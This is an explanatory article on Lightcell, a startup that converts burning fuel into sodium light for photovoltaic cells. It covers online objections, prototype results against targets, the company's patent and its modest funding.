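
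Batteries are also getting lighter, and another user expected them to store 500 watt-hours per kilogram within a few years. Petrol holds about 12,000, so even a generator with an efficiency of 20 percent would get 2,400 from each kilogram of fuel. On a long enough flight, that easily makes up for the generator's weight. But the same argument applies equally to ordinary small engines, and Fong put the efficiency of small diesels and turbines at close to 20 percent, so Lightcell has to beat those engines as well as batteries.

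When someone mentioned that the largest gas turbines reach 64 percent efficiency, Fong replied that she hoped to get there eventually but wanted to start in a market where Lightcell could have a tenfold advantage. This is a change from LightSail, which targeted the grid first. Fong told The Deep View that she was looking for customers for whom weight is a problem, such as makers of drones and walking robots that run for half an hour on a battery.

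A user called nabla9 raised a more damaging objection about the cost of hydrogen, but got the sums wrong. Nabla9 calculated that storage alone would add €0.50 to €2.50 to each kilowatt-hour. This assumed that a litre of hydrogen weighs 90 grams, which is more than even liquid hydrogen weighs, and mistook a forecast of hydrogen's overall cost, €2.80 to €15.65 per kilogram, for the cost of storing it. A kilogram of hydrogen holds about 33 kilowatt-hours, so at 50 percent efficiency the fuel would cost between €0.17 and €0.94 per kilowatt-hour of electricity. European businesses were paying an average of €0.19 for grid power, so hydrogen would make sense mainly where there is no grid connection, or when grid power is scarce. Fong did not reply to this objection.

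When asked about nitrogen oxides, pollutants that form when air gets very hot, Fong said she planned to keep the exhaust above 1,300 °C for up to about a second so that most of them would break down. She added that the team still had to validate this. The plan looks too optimistic, because nitric oxide, the main pollutant of the group, breaks down extremely slowly at 1,300 °C and would need a much hotter exhaust or a catalyst. Burning the fuel in pure oxygen would avoid most of the problem, and Fong thought that might be worthwhile for a stationary plant.

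Others worried about the sodium, which reacts violently with water. Lightcell adds it as ordinary salt, which is safe to handle, but hot salt vapour attacks many materials. Fong said sapphire tubes had shown no degradation, while quartz degraded slowly. She hoped to recover at least 99.9 percent of the salt. If recovery reaches 99.9 percent and the flame needs salt equal to 3 percent of the fuel's weight, the loss would be 0.003 percent of the fuel's weight, and a reserve weighing 1 percent of a full tank of fuel would last for more than 300 tanks.

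### Prototypes, patent and funding

Fong and her father ran the first experiments in her parents' garden shed in Canada, where they aimed a torch at a steel spoon. The light was so bright that she still saw an after-image the next day.

Fong (2025) reports in *Building Portable Dyson Spheres* that the shed experiments passed 300,000 nits (candelas per square metre, a measure of brightness) within a few months. In 2023 the team reached 670,000 nits at its San Francisco laboratory, but the heat eroded the torch and quartz tubes and cracked the sapphire. The team spent the next two years mostly on parts that could survive continuous use. It settled on alumina, a ceramic that tolerates molten salt but is so stiff that it needs curved shapes to accommodate expansion when heated.

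In April 2024 the team was still burning propane with pure oxygen in some experiments. Fong called this "kind of cheating", because pure oxygen makes a hotter flame than air does, even if the heat exchanger isn't working.

| | Target | Best reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 1,000,000 nits | 670,000 nits, while damaging the equipment |
| Light to electricity | 70–80% | 60% |
| Fuel to light | 60–70% before sale | None published |
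| Wire to wire | 40% | None published |
| Power per kilogram | More than 1 kW at first, later at least 5 kW | None published |
| Power and size | At least 10 kW in under 4 litres | None published |

If all the light is sodium yellow, a brightness of 670,000 nits corresponds to roughly 4 kilowatts of light per square metre at the tube's surface. Cells that are 60 percent efficient would convert that into about 2.4 kilowatts of electricity per square metre. The cells in the 2022 experiment produced about ten times as much.

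The size target is much further away. A 4-litre cylinder twice as tall as it is wide has about 0.12 square metres of side wall. To get 10 kilowatts from cells covering that wall, the light would have to be about 35 times as intense as in 2023. Several narrower tubes would provide more area and lower the required intensity, but they would have to share the space with the heat exchanger.

Lightcell's website also mentions "3000 suns" of yellow light. In the thread that curl-up started, Fong answered "correct" to a comment that compared this with the 500 to 1,000 suns in solar concentrators, where one sun means a kilowatt per square metre. By that definition, 3,000 suns is not credible for a flame. Hot gas cannot emit more light than an ideal glowing body at the same temperature, unless chemical reactions excite the sodium directly. At 3,000 °C, the highest flame temperature Fong has mentioned,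 such a body emits less than 1,000 kilowatts of visible light per square metre across all colours. The website's figure may instead be based on a comparison with only the narrow yellow band of sunlight.

Lightcell has a US patent on the basic design, *Apparatus and methods for efficient conversion of heat to electricity* (Fong, Crane and colleagues, 2024). The inventors applied for it in November 2023 and received it a year later. An invention must be new to be patented, but its inventors do not have to show that it reaches a particular efficiency.

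The company has raised far less than LightSail did. By April 2024 it had raised about $1 million, mostly from people who followed Fong on Twitter. They invested through SAFEs, agreements under which an investor pays now and receives shares in a later funding round. Fong refused to negotiate the terms. She said that government and nonprofit funders had often shortlisted Lightcell but never funded it, and that the company earned a little extra money from advertising and selling blankets.

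In November 2025, Fong announced that Terraform Industries, which is developing ways to make hydrogen and synthetic fuels, had also invested through a SAFE, but she did not give the amount. The two companies' products could work well together, because splitting water to make hydrogen also produces oxygen, which Lightcell could use for a hotter flame. In the same post, Fong said she hoped to pass a million nits by New Year. Outside X (formerly Twitter), where she posts many of her updates, there seem to be no public reports from 2026 on whether the team reached that goal, on any electricity the device has produced, or on new funding.
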